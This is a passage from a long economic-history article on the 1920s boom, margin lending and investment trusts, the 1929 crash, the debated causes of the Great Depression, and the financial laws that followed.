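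Some of this building was reckless. A study from the period counted 335,000 vacant lots in Cook County, which includes Chicago, in 1928 and estimated that developers would need until 1960 to sell the plots already laid out. Builders also failed to allow for the immigration laws of the early 1920s, which reduced the number of new households. Gordon cites a simulation by Hickman (1974) in which this change in population alone would have cut housing starts by 49% between 1925 and 1930.

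Nationally, though, much of the boom may have been catching up after the First World War, which had held back house-building. White used the pre-war relationship between construction, output, population and mortgage rates to estimate how much would have been built without the war. On that estimate, much of the apparent bubble in the national figures disappears. Gordon withdrew his earlier claim that home-building in the mid-1920s took a record share of the economy. His revised figures put its peak at 4.8% of GDP, close to the 4.6% of 2000.

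The housing bust did not cause a banking crisis. According to White, banks had enough capital and had lent cautiously, so the fall in house prices did little to threaten them. By the third quarter of 1929 Manhattan property had recovered completely, probably with help from Wall Street profits.

### Buying shares with borrowed money

Regulations made it hard for American banks to give long-term loans to the new giant companies, so the companies relied on their own profits and on selling securities. New issues of common stock (ordinary shares) rose from $500–600 million a year in 1924–27 to $4.4 billion in 1929. Banks set up subsidiaries to sell these shares, often to people who had never owned any. *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?* (Rappoport and White, 1991) provides these figures and also describes how buyers borrowed.

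In the mid-1920s a share buyer typically put down 20–25% of the price and took a margin loan from the broker for the rest. The broker raised the money by pledging the shares to a bank or another lender. Newspapers closely followed these second loans, known as brokers' loans. In 1926 banks asked for shares worth $125 for every $100 they lent. Most brokers' loans were call loans, which the lender could demand back before 12.15 p.m. on any day and collect that afternoon. Fixed loans of 60 days or more made up 21–32% of the total in 1926 and 1927, but under 10% after mid-1928.

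Brokers' loans almost doubled, from $4.4 billion at the start of 1928 to $8.5 billion on 1 October 1929, and banks supplied a shrinking share of the money. In early October 1929, New York brokers owed banks $1.9 billion and other lenders $6.6 billion, according to Borowiecki and colleagues. The magazine Financial History (2019) reports that just over half of the non-bank money came from companies with cash to spare and the rest from abroad. Borrowers were paying well over 10% interest.

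Irving Fisher (1930), in *The Stock Market Crash—and After*, reports a contemporary's complaint that the New York banks had stopped lending to share buyers after October 1927 and left the market dependent on "irresponsible" lenders. Fisher, a Yale economist, was the best-known defender of 1929 share prices. He also quotes an American Bankers' Association resolution that said industrial companies were raising more of their working capital by selling securities and often held idle cash. Fisher adds that this cash was drawn to the high rates paid in the stock market. A company could therefore sell shares at a high price and lend the proceeds to people buying shares. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had little control over such lenders.

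Even so, brokers' loans stayed at a roughly constant share of the value of the New York Stock Exchange's shares from 1926 until the crash. Borowiecki and colleagues estimate that margin lending, including brokers' own funds and direct bank loans to investors, totalled $22.1 billion in the autumn of 1929, about 18% of the value of all American shares. About 600,000 of the 1.55 million brokerage accounts were margin accounts.

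Lenders were also becoming stricter. By mid-1929 many brokers asked buyers to put down 40–50% of a stock's price, up from 25% or less. This is the opposite of the decline in loan quality that Minsky described. But the loans became shorter, and buyers relied more and more on rising prices to pay the interest.

RCA is an example of that reliance. RCA and General Motors were the two most heavily traded shares of the boom, and RCA had never paid a dividend. At the end of August 1929 it sold for 56.4 times its profits for the year, against 13.2 times for General Motors. An investor who bought $10,000 of RCA shares with $5,000 of savings and a $5,000 loan at 10% would have owed $500 a year in interest. The investor's share of RCA's profits would have been $177, none of it paid out, so the shares had to rise 5% a year just to cover the interest. A $10,000 holding of General Motors shares represented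 $758 of yearly profits. General Motors' president had promised to pay out 60% of profits, which would have covered about $455 of the interest.

### Companies stacked on companies

An investment trust was a company that owned shares in other companies and sold its own shares to the public. The number of trusts grew from 40 in 1921 to 750 in 1929. Trusts let small savers hold a range of investments that would otherwise have been hard to afford. Trusts also borrowed, typically raising about half of their money from bonds and preferred shares, which pay a fixed return. Many owned shares in other trusts, which multiplied the effect of the borrowing.

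Suppose trust A holds $100 of ordinary company shares and has funded half of them with bonds, so its own shares are worth $50. Trust B buys A's shares and also funds half of the purchase with bonds, and trust C does the same with B's shares. If the company shares fall by 10%, A's shares fall by 20%, B's by 40% and C's by 80%.

Promoters had their own reason to build trusts in layers, because investors often paid far more for a trust's shares than its holdings were worth. At a 50% premium, a trust holding $100 of shares could sell for $150, and a second trust holding the first could sell for $225. *The Bubble of 1929* (De Long and Shleifer, 1990) describes how Goldman Sachs did this. The bank set up the Goldman Sachs Trading Company in December 1928 with about $100 million. One of that company's largest holdings was another Goldman trust, the Shenandoah Corporation, which in 1929 organised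 a third, the Blue Ridge Corporation, and invested heavily in its stock.

Investment trusts issued almost $1.9 billion of shares in 1929, about half of it between July and September. Much of the money that the stock market raised at its height therefore went to trusts, which used it to buy existing shares rather than to build anything. The trusts issued $3.4 billion over the 1920s, less than 3% of the value of American shares and too little to have raised prices much across the market. Because their debts had fixed terms, they did not have to sell at once when prices fell in the autumn of 1929, as investors with margin loans did.

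Utility holding companies used a similar structure to gain control of electricity and gas suppliers. Samuel Insull, who had built up Chicago's electricity supply, ran one of the best-known groups. Merging local power companies made sense because large plants and long transmission lines made electricity cheaper, but the financing was riskier. For example, a power company with $100 million of assets might be funded half by bonds and half by voting shares. A holding company could control it by buying just over half of the shares, for about $25 million. If the holding company raised half of that from bonds too, a second holding company could control the first for a little over $6 million. Each layer of bonds depended on dividends from the layer below, so one bad year at the power company could leave the companies above it unable to pay their interest.

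### Were shares overpriced?

The collapse that followed does not show whether stock prices were too high in 1929. The Dow Jones index fell 82% between August 1929 and June 1932, but the real earnings of S&P companies also fell, from $17.10 a share to $5.80, and few people in 1929 expected a depression. Economists have therefore looked for evidence in prices and interest rates from before the crash.

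Rappoport and White looked for evidence of a bubble in the interest rate on brokers' loans. Short-term rates normally move together, but in 1928 and 1929 brokers paid far more than other borrowers. The usual reasons for charging more were absent, since share prices were no more volatile than before and lenders were taking more security. Rappoport and White inferred that lenders feared a large fall in share prices. In their model, the bubble part of a share's price may burst at any time. If a borrower puts down 40% on $100 of shares, the lender is owed $60. When the bubble makes up 30% of the price, a burst leaves shares worth $70, which still cover the loan. When it makes up half, a burst leaves shares worth only $50, and the lender charges more interest for that risk.

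The model fits the quarterly data best with a bubble that becomes visible in late 1927 and grows 22% a quarter until the third quarter of 1929. In a later paper, Rappoport and White used the same loans to estimate that lenders were allowing for a crash of 25–50%.

A published reply, *In Search of Stock Market Bubbles* (1995), objected that this is not statistical evidence of a bubble and that the case rests entirely on how Rappoport and White interpret the gap between interest rates. Fisher's account suggests another interpretation. If the New York banks had pulled back while demand for loans kept growing, brokers would have had to pay more to attract other lenders, even if no one feared a crash.

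The higher down payments are harder to explain by scarcity alone. Lenders in a strong position could have just raised their rates, but they also asked for more protection against a fall in share prices. The bank J. P. Morgan cut its requirement from 40% to 25% immediately after the crash because it thought the danger had shrunk. Fear of a fall therefore better explains at least part of the gap.

De Long and Shleifer studied investment trusts, whose right price is easy to calculate. A trust that owns $100 of shares is worth about $100, so their test largely avoids Fama's objection that nobody can say what the right price is. The median established trust sold for 37% more than its holdings were worth in the first quarter of 1929, 47% more in the third quarter, and 8% less by December. Since the Second World War the typical trust has sold at a discount.

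Investment trusts sold for more than their holdings were worth, and promoters attributed the difference to the managers' skill. In September 1929, *The Magazine of Wall Street* advised that a trust with an excellent record might reasonably sell for 150–200% above the value of its holdings. The premiums vanished three months later, though the same managers were still in charge.

To extend the result to the whole market, De Long and Shleifer compared trust premiums with an estimate of how far the S&P index stood above its fundamental value. For each extra percentage point in the median trust premium, the index was about 0.47% higher. Trusts normally sold at a discount of about 15%, so the premium of 47% was 62 points above normal, which implies that the index was roughly 30% too high. This step is the weakest part of the argument, because it relies on a few years of quarterly data and assumes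 that the people buying trusts also set the prices of other shares, such as General Motors. They defend it by pointing out that individuals dominated trading in all shares at the time. Even so, they attribute only about a fifth of the rise in prices from 1927 to 1929 to irrational optimism.

Stockbrokers also seem to have had doubts. *Anticipating the Stock Market Crash of 1929* (White, 2006) examines the price of seats on the New York Stock Exchange, which gave their owners the right to trade on its floor. A seat should become more valuable when share prices and trading volumes rise. By July 1929 White's model implied a price of $675,000, but buyers were paying only $575,000, after adjusting for a 25% increase in the number of seats that February. The shortfall is suggestive but weak evidence on its own, because the model explains only about 5% of the monthly variation in seat returns from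 1920 to 1927, the years used to fit it.

*The 1929 Stock Market* (McGrattan and Prescott, 2003) makes the main argument that shares were not overpriced. It argues that a company should be worth the after-tax value of its productive assets, including intangible assets such as patents, research and ways of organising work. In 1929 the after-tax value of American corporations' buildings, equipment, inventories and land was 1.26 times the country's yearly output. The stock market valued the corporations at up to 1.67 times output, which would mean prices were up to a third too high if intangible assets were not counted.

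McGrattan and Prescott then estimated the intangible assets from profits. Corporations earned about 5.9% on their tangible assets, while assets elsewhere in the economy earned 4.73%. If capital earns the same return everywhere, the extra profit must come from assets the accounts leave out. With the economy growing at 2.6% a year, these intangible assets come to about 61% of the tangible ones. Adding them brings the value of corporations to 1.9 times output, which would make the market slightly undervalued.

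The result depends heavily on the assumed return. At 5.5% instead of 4.73%, the same formula gives a corporate value of about 1.4 times output, and the market looks almost 20% too expensive. The method also assumes that the profits of 1925–29, which were high by post-war standards, would last. Buyers in 1929 assumed the same, so the calculation shows that the prices they paid were consistent with their hopes, but not whether those hopes were reasonable.

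*Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (Nicholas, 2008) examines how investors valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Investors valued patents much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they responded to the quality of the inventions. Nicholas concludes that innovation was an important driver of the late-1920s rise in share prices. He finds that the crash did not significantly lower the value of patents relative to physical assets.

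This is good evidence that investors had not been fooled by new technology in particular, because if they had been, patents should have lost the most value. It is weaker evidence that the market as a whole was fairly priced, because general overoptimism would have raised the prices of patents and factories together.

Averages also hide large differences between industries. The table uses McGrattan and Prescott's figures for share values at the end of August 1929 and profits for that year.

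| Company or group | Value of shares | Profit | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Power & Light | $352m | $3.3m | 105.4 |
| Consolidated Edison of New York | $1,887m | $32.1m | 58.7 |
| RCA | $648m | $11.5m | 56.4 |
| General Electric | $2,852m | $77.3m | 36.9 |
| 20 large utilities | $8,702m | $263m | 33.1 |
| 50 large industrial companies | $26,086m | $1,421m | 18.4 |
| 20 large railways | $8,361m | $617m | 13.6 |
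| General Motors | $3,132m | $236.5m | 13.2 |

Barrie Wigmore's 1985 history of the crash, which examined the market share by share, found the same pattern. Shares in utilities, investment trusts and banks sold for as much as 100 times earnings, while prices in other industries stayed quite reasonable. Some managers said publicly that their own companies' shares were too expensive, including those of Brooklyn Edison, an electricity company, and A. P. Giannini, the head of the company that became Bank of America.

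Wigmore's finding reconciles much of the evidence, because a few industries can be heavily overpriced while the market as a whole looks only slightly expensive. Utilities, including telephone and transit companies, made up about 17% of the value of listed shares. Pricing them like industrial companies would have cut the market's total value by only about 7.5%. De Long and Shleifer's estimate of 30% can therefore be right only if ordinary industrial companies were overpriced too, and the evidence for that is much thinner.

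RCA was one of the extreme cases. Suppose an investor wanted a return of 9% a year, received no dividends, and expected to sell after ten years at 17.5 times earnings, a typical ratio for industrial companies in 1929. RCA's profits would have had to grow by about 22.5% a year, to $88 million. General Electric, worth more than four times as much as RCA, earned $77 million in 1929.

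## The crash of 1929 and the Great Depression

American share prices fell by nearly half in ten weeks in the autumn of 1929. By 1933 the country's output had fallen by almost 30%, and unemployment had risen from about 3% to nearly 25%. Most economists attribute the Depression less to the crash than to what came afterwards, especially bank failures, falling prices and the choices of central banks. Popular histories often treat the crash as the cause. Klein (2001), in *The Stock Market Crash of 1929*, reviewed seventy years of writing on the crash and found little agreement about its causes or consequences.

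### Ten weeks in the autumn

The Dow Jones index peaked at 381 on 3 September and had fallen 12.5% by 18 October. Investors had some reason to sell, though none of the news was disastrous. Industrial production had been falling since June. In September the companies of the British financier Clarence Hatry collapsed in a fraud. In October regulators in Massachusetts refused to let Boston's Edison company split its shares, a setback for utility stocks, which were expensive.

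The Dow then fell another 40% in less than four weeks, and no news in those weeks comes close to explaining a loss of that size. On Thursday 24 October sellers overwhelmed the exchange until a group of bankers, organised by Thomas Lamont of J. P. Morgan, began buying, and the Dow ended the day only 2% lower. It fell almost 13% the following Monday and nearly 12% on Tuesday 29 October. The exchange shortened its trading day from five hours to three so that brokers could catch up on paperwork. The Dow reached its low for the year, 199, in mid-November.

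Irving Fisher considered more than a dozen proposed causes in *The stock market crash*, including the pending tariff increase and the tax on capital gains. He thought that sound expectations of profit had led investors to borrow too much, and that short sellers, who sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, then set off forced sales and panic. His defence of 1929 share prices has not held up well, but later research supports him on the borrowing.

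### How margin calls could bring down the market

Borowiecki and colleagues argue that lenders made the market fragile while trying to protect themselves. The larger stakes that brokers demanded during the first nine months of 1929 brought borrowers closer to the point where they would have to add money or sell. Modest price falls in September and early October pushed many past that point and set off a spiral of forced sales.

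Suppose an investor buys a share for $100, paying $25 and borrowing $75. The price rises to $140, so the investor's stake is now $65, or 46% of the share's value. If the broker requires a stake of at least 25%, the price can fall to $100 without triggering a margin call. If the broker raises the requirement to 40%, the price can fall only to $125. A 12.5% fall, as much as the Dow lost by 18 October, takes the share from $140 to $122.50 and triggers a margin call.

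An investor at a 40% margin limit with no spare cash has to sell 1.5% of the holding for every further 1% fall in price. People who invest their own savings usually buy more shares only if the price drops. If a 1% fall forces the sale of more shares than other investors will buy at the lower price, the price has to fall again.

Borowiecki and colleagues measure this danger with what they call the minimum market size for stability. It depends on how much the borrowers own, how heavily they have borrowed and how readily other investors buy when prices fall. In a simple version, borrowers at their limit own shares worth A, which is λ times their own money, and other investors increase their holdings by η% for each 1% fall in price. The market is then unstable if it is smaller than A × [1 + (λ − 1)/η].

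The table applies this simple version to 1929, using the paper's estimate of margin lending and a market worth roughly $123 billion. The 40% requirement, which makes λ equal to 2.5, and the buying rates are illustrative assumptions.

| Borrowers at their limit | Extra buying by others for each 1% fall | Minimum market size | Market of $123bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5% | $74bn | Stable |
| All | 1% | $92bn | Stable |
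| All | 0.5% | $147bn | Unstable |

A market can become unstable without any rise in total debt if more borrowers reach their limits. The theory therefore explains the timing of the crash better than accounts that rely only on high share prices, since prices had been high for many months. Its weak point is η, because nobody can observe how much investors would have bought at prices that had not yet occurred, and different values give completely different results.

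Trading records support the idea that the market ran short of buyers. Cadorel (2024), in *The 1929 crash of the New York stock exchange*, estimates that the gap between buying and selling prices widened about fourfold during the crash. He attributes the shortage of buyers to the liquidation of margin loans, and estimates that it explains about a fifth of the variation in daily returns on individual shares. Fear and bad news could explain much of the rest.

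Better evidence on forced selling comes from other crashes. In May 1927 the German central bank made banks cut their margin lending, and some banks cut far more than others. Gissler (2015), in *A margin call gone wrong*, used these differences, along with the close ties between German banks and particular companies, to separate the effect of the lending cut from the effect of general bad news. He concluded that the cut disrupted the stock market. In 2015 Shanghai's market lost almost 40% in a month, and modern records let researchers follow individual accounts. Chicago Booth's *What Causes Stock Market Crashes, from Shanghai to Wall Street* describes how this crash helped confirm the forced-sale theory of 1929. Investors near their borrowing limits sold heavily, and the shares they held fell further than others and later recovered.

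The Dow also recovered, regaining about half of its autumn losses by April 1930, as we would expect if forced sales had pushed prices too low.

### A recession that had already begun

The NBER dates the start of the recession to August 1929, two months before the worst of the crash. In *Money, Gold, and the Great Depression* (2004), Ben Bernanke, who studied the Depression as an academic and later chaired the Federal Reserve, treats the crash as largely a result of the slowdown and of the high interest rates that preceded it.

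The Fed had begun to raise interest rates in the spring of 1928. There was little sign of inflation, and the economy had only just come out of a recession, but officials wanted to stop banks from lending to people who were buying shares. When persuasion failed, they made borrowing more expensive for everyone, including firms that had nothing to do with Wall Street.

Officials also disagreed with each other. In February 1929 the New York Fed voted to raise its lending rate from 5% to 6%, and the Federal Reserve Board in Washington overruled it. The Board blocked nine more attempts, according to Klein, before it agreed on 9 August. The increase came in the month the recession began. An earlier increase might have cooled the market with less harm, although the New York Fed's critics could reply that it would have hurt business sooner.

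Many economists doubt that the tightening was severe enough to cause a catastrophe. It came when house-building and other investment were already well below their peaks, as Gordon describes. The tightening and this weakness together can explain an ordinary recession, but not a fall in output of almost 30%. By comparison, output fell by 3.4% in the severe American recession of 1973–75.

### Uncertainty and consumer spending

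The crash made shareholders poorer, but most Americans owned no shares. In *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* (1990), Christina Romer argued that the crash hurt the economy in a different way. Large swings in share prices made people unsure about their future incomes, so they put off purchases that would be hard to reverse. A family worried about its wages still has to buy food, but it can wait another year to replace its car.

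Romer found that volatile share prices were followed by a large drop in the production of durable goods such as cars, while the direct effect of lost wealth was negligible. This would help explain why the downturn got worse so quickly in late 1929, before the banks were in trouble. It is also consistent with *Stock volatility, return jumps and uncertainty shocks during the Great Depression* (Mathy, 2016), which reports that stock volatility reached record highs in the 1930s.

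Romer's finding, however, depends on allowing consumers only three months to respond to share prices. Allowing twelve months or more reverses the conclusion, so that lost wealth matters and uncertainty does not. The crash reduced spending either way, but the estimates cannot establish whether it did so through lost wealth or uncertainty. High volatility later in the decade is also weak evidence for her theory, because bank failures and falling output would have made share prices volatile.

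Few people in early 1930 could have known that they were in a depression. Robert Sobel, a historian of Wall Street whom Klein discusses, pointed out that the banks had remained solvent through the crash and that the wave of closures came a year later. *Critical Market Crashes* cites a statistical study by Coe (2002), which dates the start of the prolonged crisis to the first banking panic, in October 1930, rather than to the stock market crash.

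### Bank failures and the loss of money and credit

About 9,000 American banks failed during the Depression. Between December 1930 and March 1933, roughly half of the country's banks closed or merged. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that these failures turned the recession into a depression by destroying bank deposits, which made up most of the money supply. The money supply fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933.

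Even banks that stay open can contribute to the fall. Suppose banks want cash equal to a tenth of their deposits and hold $10 against $100. If worried customers withdraw $5 to keep at home, the remaining $5 can support only $50 of deposits. The banks call in loans, and borrowers use their deposits to repay them. The public ends up with $50 in deposits and $5 in cash, down from $100 in deposits. A central bank could prevent this by lending the banks $5.

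The Fed rarely did so. Many of its officials accepted the "liquidationist" view, associated with Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon, that weak banks had to fail before the system could recover. Most of the failing banks were also small and outside the Federal Reserve System, so officials paid them less attention.

Peter Temin, an economic historian, objected in 1976 that Friedman and Schwartz had assumed, without showing, that the shrinking money supply caused the slump. When incomes fall, people need less money for purchases, so the slump itself might shrink the money supply. He argued that the demand for money fell faster than the supply during 1930 and most of 1931. The low interest rates of those years fit his argument, since a shortage of money should have pushed rates up. Economists mostly accept that monetary forces mattered from 1931 to 1933, when the economy shrank fastest.

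Bernanke's 1983 research described a second effect of bank failures, the loss of credit. A local bank knew which shopkeepers and farmers repaid their debts, and when it closed, that knowledge became useless. The surviving banks cut their lending instead of taking on the closed banks' customers. Sound businesses could therefore have lost their loans even if the central bank had replaced all the missing deposits.

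### Did runs kill healthy banks?

Friedman thought that many of the failed banks were sound and failed because of panic. His main example was the Bank of United States, a New York bank that failed in December 1930. In theory, panic can cause a sound bank to fail. A bank that owes its depositors $100 and holds $15 in cash and loans with a face value of $95 can pay everyone as long as the loans are worth at least $85, or about 89 cents on the dollar. If the bank has to close, a receiver might collect 5% less on the loans than the banker would have. The loans would then have to be worth at least about 94 cents on the dollar for the bank to survive a run. Between 89 and 94 cents, the bank survives if depositors stay and fails if they all run. Below 89 cents, it fails either way.

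*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) tested how many failed banks were in the middle range, using balance sheets that go back to 1863. It found that failing banks had usually been losing money for years, and that failures with runs were as predictable as failures without them. Runs on solvent banks account for less than 8% of failures before deposit insurance if closing a bank destroys no value, and for 22% if it destroys a fifth of the bank's value. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reports that receivers collected only enough to cover 75% of what the average failed bank owed. The Bank of United States grew rapidly in the 1920s, made large property loans and hid its problems through fraud, but examiners knew about them well before it failed.

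The Depression is a partial exception. More banks failed at its height than would be expected from their earlier accounts, and depositors withdrew more from failing banks than in other periods. The Fed's records for 1929–33 also suggest that shortages of cash mattered more than usual, though losses on loans remained the main problem. The historical data cover only national banks, which held federal charters, so they leave out many of the small state banks that failed.

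The solvency evidence weakens Friedman's claim about panic more than his claim about money. A mortgage that was bad in 1932 might have been good if wages and property prices had held up. Many banks were probably insolvent because of the slump, and their failure then made it worse.

### Falling prices and fixed debts

Prices fell by nearly 10% a year in the early 1930s, while debts stayed the same in dollars. A farmer with a $5,000 mortgage owes 5,000 bushels of wheat when wheat sells for $1 a bushel and 10,000 when it sells for 50 cents. Falling prices also raised the real cost of new loans. A one-year loan at 5% has a real cost of about 17% if prices fall 10% before repayment. Many Fed officials looked only at the low official rates and concluded that borrowing was already cheap.

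Fisher, who had lost a fortune in the crash, built a theory around this in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933). Distressed borrowers sell goods and assets to repay their loans. Their sales push prices down, and repaying loans also destroys bank deposits, which lowers prices further. The fall in prices raises the real burden of the remaining debt. He estimated that Americans had cut their debts by about 20% in dollars between 1929 and early 1933, but that a dollar bought about 75% more goods at wholesale prices, so the real burden rose by about 40% (0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4). The process is a slower version of a margin call, because selling to reduce debt makes everyone's position worse.

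The main objection to Fisher's theory is that creditors gain what debtors lose from falling prices. If creditors spent their gains, total demand would not change. But debtors had borrowed because they wanted to spend more than they had, so they probably cut back by more than creditors increased their spending. When debtors defaulted, as many did, their creditors didn't gain at all. The losses fell on the banks, which links Fisher's account to Bernanke's.

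### Gold spreads the slump abroad

By 1929 most countries had promised to exchange their currencies for a fixed amount of gold. This fixed exchange rates and tied interest rates together. If New York offered higher rates than London, investors moved their money to New York, and the Bank of England lost gold until it raised its own rates. When the Fed tightened in 1928 to restrain Wall Street, it forced tightening on countries that had no stock market boom. France added to the pressure by building up its gold reserves at other countries' expense.

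*Golden Fetters* (1992), by the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, is the best-known account of this process. The gold standard had worked before the First World War partly because investors never doubted governments' commitment to it and central banks sometimes lent each other gold. By the late 1920s, neither that confidence nor that lending was reliable. Governments had large war debts, and new labour parties did not want to defend a currency if it meant unemployment.

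The gold standard broke down in stages. In September 1931 speculators exchanged pounds for gold until Britain abandoned the standard, then turned to the dollar. The Fed raised interest rates sharply to stop the loss of gold. This preserved the dollar's gold value, but the Fed did so while American banks were failing and prices were falling.

Countries that left the gold standard early recovered early. Britain and Scandinavia left in 1931 and recovered well before France and Belgium, which stayed on gold until 1935 or 1936. China used silver and avoided most of the Depression. Economists have since found the same pattern in dozens of countries. This evidence partly answers Temin. Many countries had to cut their money supply because of decisions made abroad, and their output fell afterwards, so in those countries the fall in the money supply was more likely a cause of the fall in output than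 a result of it.

The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since governments chose when to leave the gold standard. But Britain left because it was running out of gold, not because it expected a recovery, so its later recovery is hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

The gold standard explains how the slump spread better than why it began in the United States. The country had the world's largest gold reserves and could have done more in 1930 than most others. Eichengreen himself wrote that economists had no consensus about the causes of the American downturn. In an interview for *The Economics of the Great Depression* (2019), Bernanke praised the gold-standard research but doubted that economists would ever have the full story. He was still unsure why wages had not adjusted faster. When prices fall and wages don't, labour becomes more expensive for employers, so they hire fewer people.

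### What could policy have prevented?

The Fed could probably not have prevented a recession in 1929, and it handled the crash itself fairly well. The New York Fed supplied emergency cash, and the city's banks took over many of the brokers' loans that other lenders were calling in. The Fed's best opportunities to limit the downturn came later, when it could have lent to banks or bought bonds to stop the money supply from shrinking.

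The Fed briefly tried the second option between April and June 1932, when it bought large amounts of government bonds under pressure from Congress. Interest rates on government and company debt fell, and the decline in prices and output seemed to stop. The Fed ended the purchases after Congress adjourned in July, and by late in the year the economy had relapsed badly. The trial was short, but the result is what Friedman and Schwartz would have predicted.

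Within weeks of becoming president in March 1933, Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank and let the dollar fall against gold. Banks could reopen only once officials had certified that they were sound. This made sense whichever theory of bank failure is right, because it kept insolvent banks shut and gave depositors a reason to trust the others. Deposit insurance followed. Letting the dollar fall meant that the Fed no longer had to defend it. Money, prices and output began to rise, and the economy grew strongly until 1937, when another tightening helped to cause a new recession. Unemployment stayed above 10% for the rest of the decade.

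Share prices fell 36% over eight weeks in the crash of October 1987, against nearly 48% in 1929, according to The Money Illusion's *What caused the 1929 crash?*, a blog post by the economist Scott Sumner. The 1987 fall included the largest one-day drop in the history of the American market. Borrowing may have played a part again. The Boston Fed's *Is Margin Lending Marginal?* reports that official investigations criticised low margin requirements on stock index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the whole market at a later date.

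Carlson's *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2006) describes a market that had largely stopped working properly. The day after the crash, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan publicly affirmed the Fed's "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity". According to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, officials also privately encouraged banks to keep lending on their usual terms. Exchanges later introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after very large falls. The New York Stock Exchange now halts trading when the S&P 500 drops by 7%, 13% and 20%.

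No recession followed the 1987 crash until 1990. The Fed's quick response deserves some of the credit, but it had a much easier task than in 1929. When the 1987 crash came, the economy was growing, prices were rising, and the dollar had no link to gold. Romer wrote that share prices "prolonged uncertainty in 1929 in a way that they did not in 1987", though she could not say whether this was the crucial difference. Because so many things differed, the comparison cannot show which one mattered most.

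Many of the savings and loan associations that failed in the decade after 1986 had been insolvent for years, like banks that failed in the early 1930s. But the government had insured most of their deposits, so the losses fell largely on taxpayers and the failures did not set off a general run on the banks.

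## Political consequences of the 1920s boom and bust

The United States and Germany both boomed in the 1920s, then went through a deep slump and a banking crisis. In November 1932 American voters replaced a Republican president with a Democrat, whose party wrote rules for banks and stock markets that lasted for decades. German voters made the Nazis the largest party in parliament in July 1932, and a year later Germany was a one-party dictatorship. Economists have since tried to measure how much of the German outcome came from the slump and how much from conditions specific to Germany.

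### American politics during the boom

Republicans held the White House from 1921 to 1933 and both houses of Congress for the first ten of those years. Andrew Mellon, Treasury Secretary for most of the period, argued that high tax rates drove rich people's savings out of business and into tax-exempt bonds. Congress cut the top income tax rate from 73% in 1921 to 25% in 1925. The cuts left the rich with more money to put into shares, but share prices rose fastest in 1928 and 1929, well after the last large cut, so tax policy explains at most a small part of the boom.

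Congress also raised import duties in 1922. This protected American manufacturers but made it harder for Europeans to earn the dollars they needed to repay their war debts to the United States. Instead, they borrowed dollars for as long as Americans would lend them.

US immigration laws in 1921 and 1924 set a quota for each country. The 1924 law based the quotas on the census of 1890, when few Italians, Poles or Russian Jews had arrived, and barred almost all Asians. Italy's yearly quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000. Total immigration fell from 805,000 in the year to June 1921 to 294,000 in the year to June 1925. Trade unions supported the limits because they wanted less competition for jobs, and the Ku Klux Klan, then near its peak membership, supported them because it wanted fewer Catholics and Jews. Unemployment was fairly low when Congress passed the 1924 law, so hostility to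 foreigners shaped policy even without a depression.

Few federal rules governed finance. No federal law required a company to publish accounts before it sold shares to the public. Many states had laws against fraudulent offerings, but sellers could get round them by selling from another state. The New York Stock Exchange was a private association that wrote its own rules, and the Federal Reserve had no power to set the down payment on a margin loan. National banks could not deal in shares, but their affiliates legally could.

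### The Smoot-Hawley tariff

Farmers missed most of the prosperity. Crop prices had collapsed in 1920–21, and President Calvin Coolidge twice vetoed bills to support them. Herbert Hoover promised farmers more tariff protection in his 1928 campaign, and Congress began work on a tariff bill in the spring of 1929, before the crash. Members then traded votes to protect industries in their own districts, and the bill meant to help farmers ended up raising hundreds of duties. More than 1,000 economists, including Irving Fisher, asked Hoover to veto it. The Senate passed the bill 44 to 42, and Hoover signed it in June 1930.

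The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act raised the average duty on taxed imports from about 40% to about 47%. Falling prices then pushed the average close to 60% by 1932, because many duties were fixed sums per unit. A duty of 40 cents on goods worth $1 is a 40% tariff, but if the price falls to 70 cents, the same duty is a 57% tariff.

American exports and imports both lost about 70% of their dollar value between 1929 and 1932, mostly because prices and incomes fell everywhere in the slump. Exports had been less than 6% of American output in 1929, too little for the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 to explain much of the Depression. The tariff did more harm to relations with other countries. Canada raised its duties on American goods, and Britain abandoned free trade in 1932. In 1934 Congress let the president negotiate lower tariffs with other countries, partly because it had set tariffs so badly itself.

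### The 1932 election and the Pecora hearings

Hoover won the 1928 election with 58% of the vote. In 1932 he lost to Franklin Roosevelt, who won 57% and carried 42 of the 48 states. Despite mass unemployment, the Socialist and Communist candidates together won about 2.5%, as Americans who wanted to punish the government mostly voted for the other established party, the Democrats.

The Senate Banking Committee began investigating Wall Street in April 1932 but made little headway until it hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, in January 1933. Pecora questioned bankers in public about their own records. Charles Mitchell, the head of National City Bank, admitted that he had sold shares to his wife at a loss and paid no income tax for 1929. His bank's affiliate had sold Peruvian government bonds to the public even though its own staff had warned that Peru was a bad risk. Mitchell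 resigned within days. Later witnesses revealed that Albert Wiggin, the head of Chase National Bank, had made about $4 million by selling his own bank's shares short during the crash, and that J. P. Morgan had offered shares below the market price to a list of influential people, including Coolidge.

None of this had caused the Depression, and some of it was legal. But the hearings ran through the banking panic of early 1933 and gave the public specific bankers to blame. They also weakened the banking lobby just as Congress was writing new laws.

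### Laws aimed at the practices of the 1920s

| Practice in the 1920s | Law | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sold new securities while telling buyers little | Securities Act, 1933 | Sellers had to register and publish their finances, and buyers could sue over false statements |
| Banks sold securities to the public through affiliates | Glass-Steagall Act, 1933 | Banks had to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities |
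| Companies lent idle cash to brokers through banks | Glass-Steagall Act, 1933 | Banks in the Federal Reserve System could no longer arrange such loans |
| Brokers chose how small a down payment to accept | Securities Exchange Act, 1934 | The Federal Reserve set a minimum |
| Groups of traders pushed prices up, and executives sold their own companies' shares short | Securities Exchange Act, 1934 | The law banned both, and the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforced it |
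| Promoters stacked holding companies on top of power suppliers | Public Utility Holding Company Act, 1935 | The SEC could break up the groups and limit their layers |
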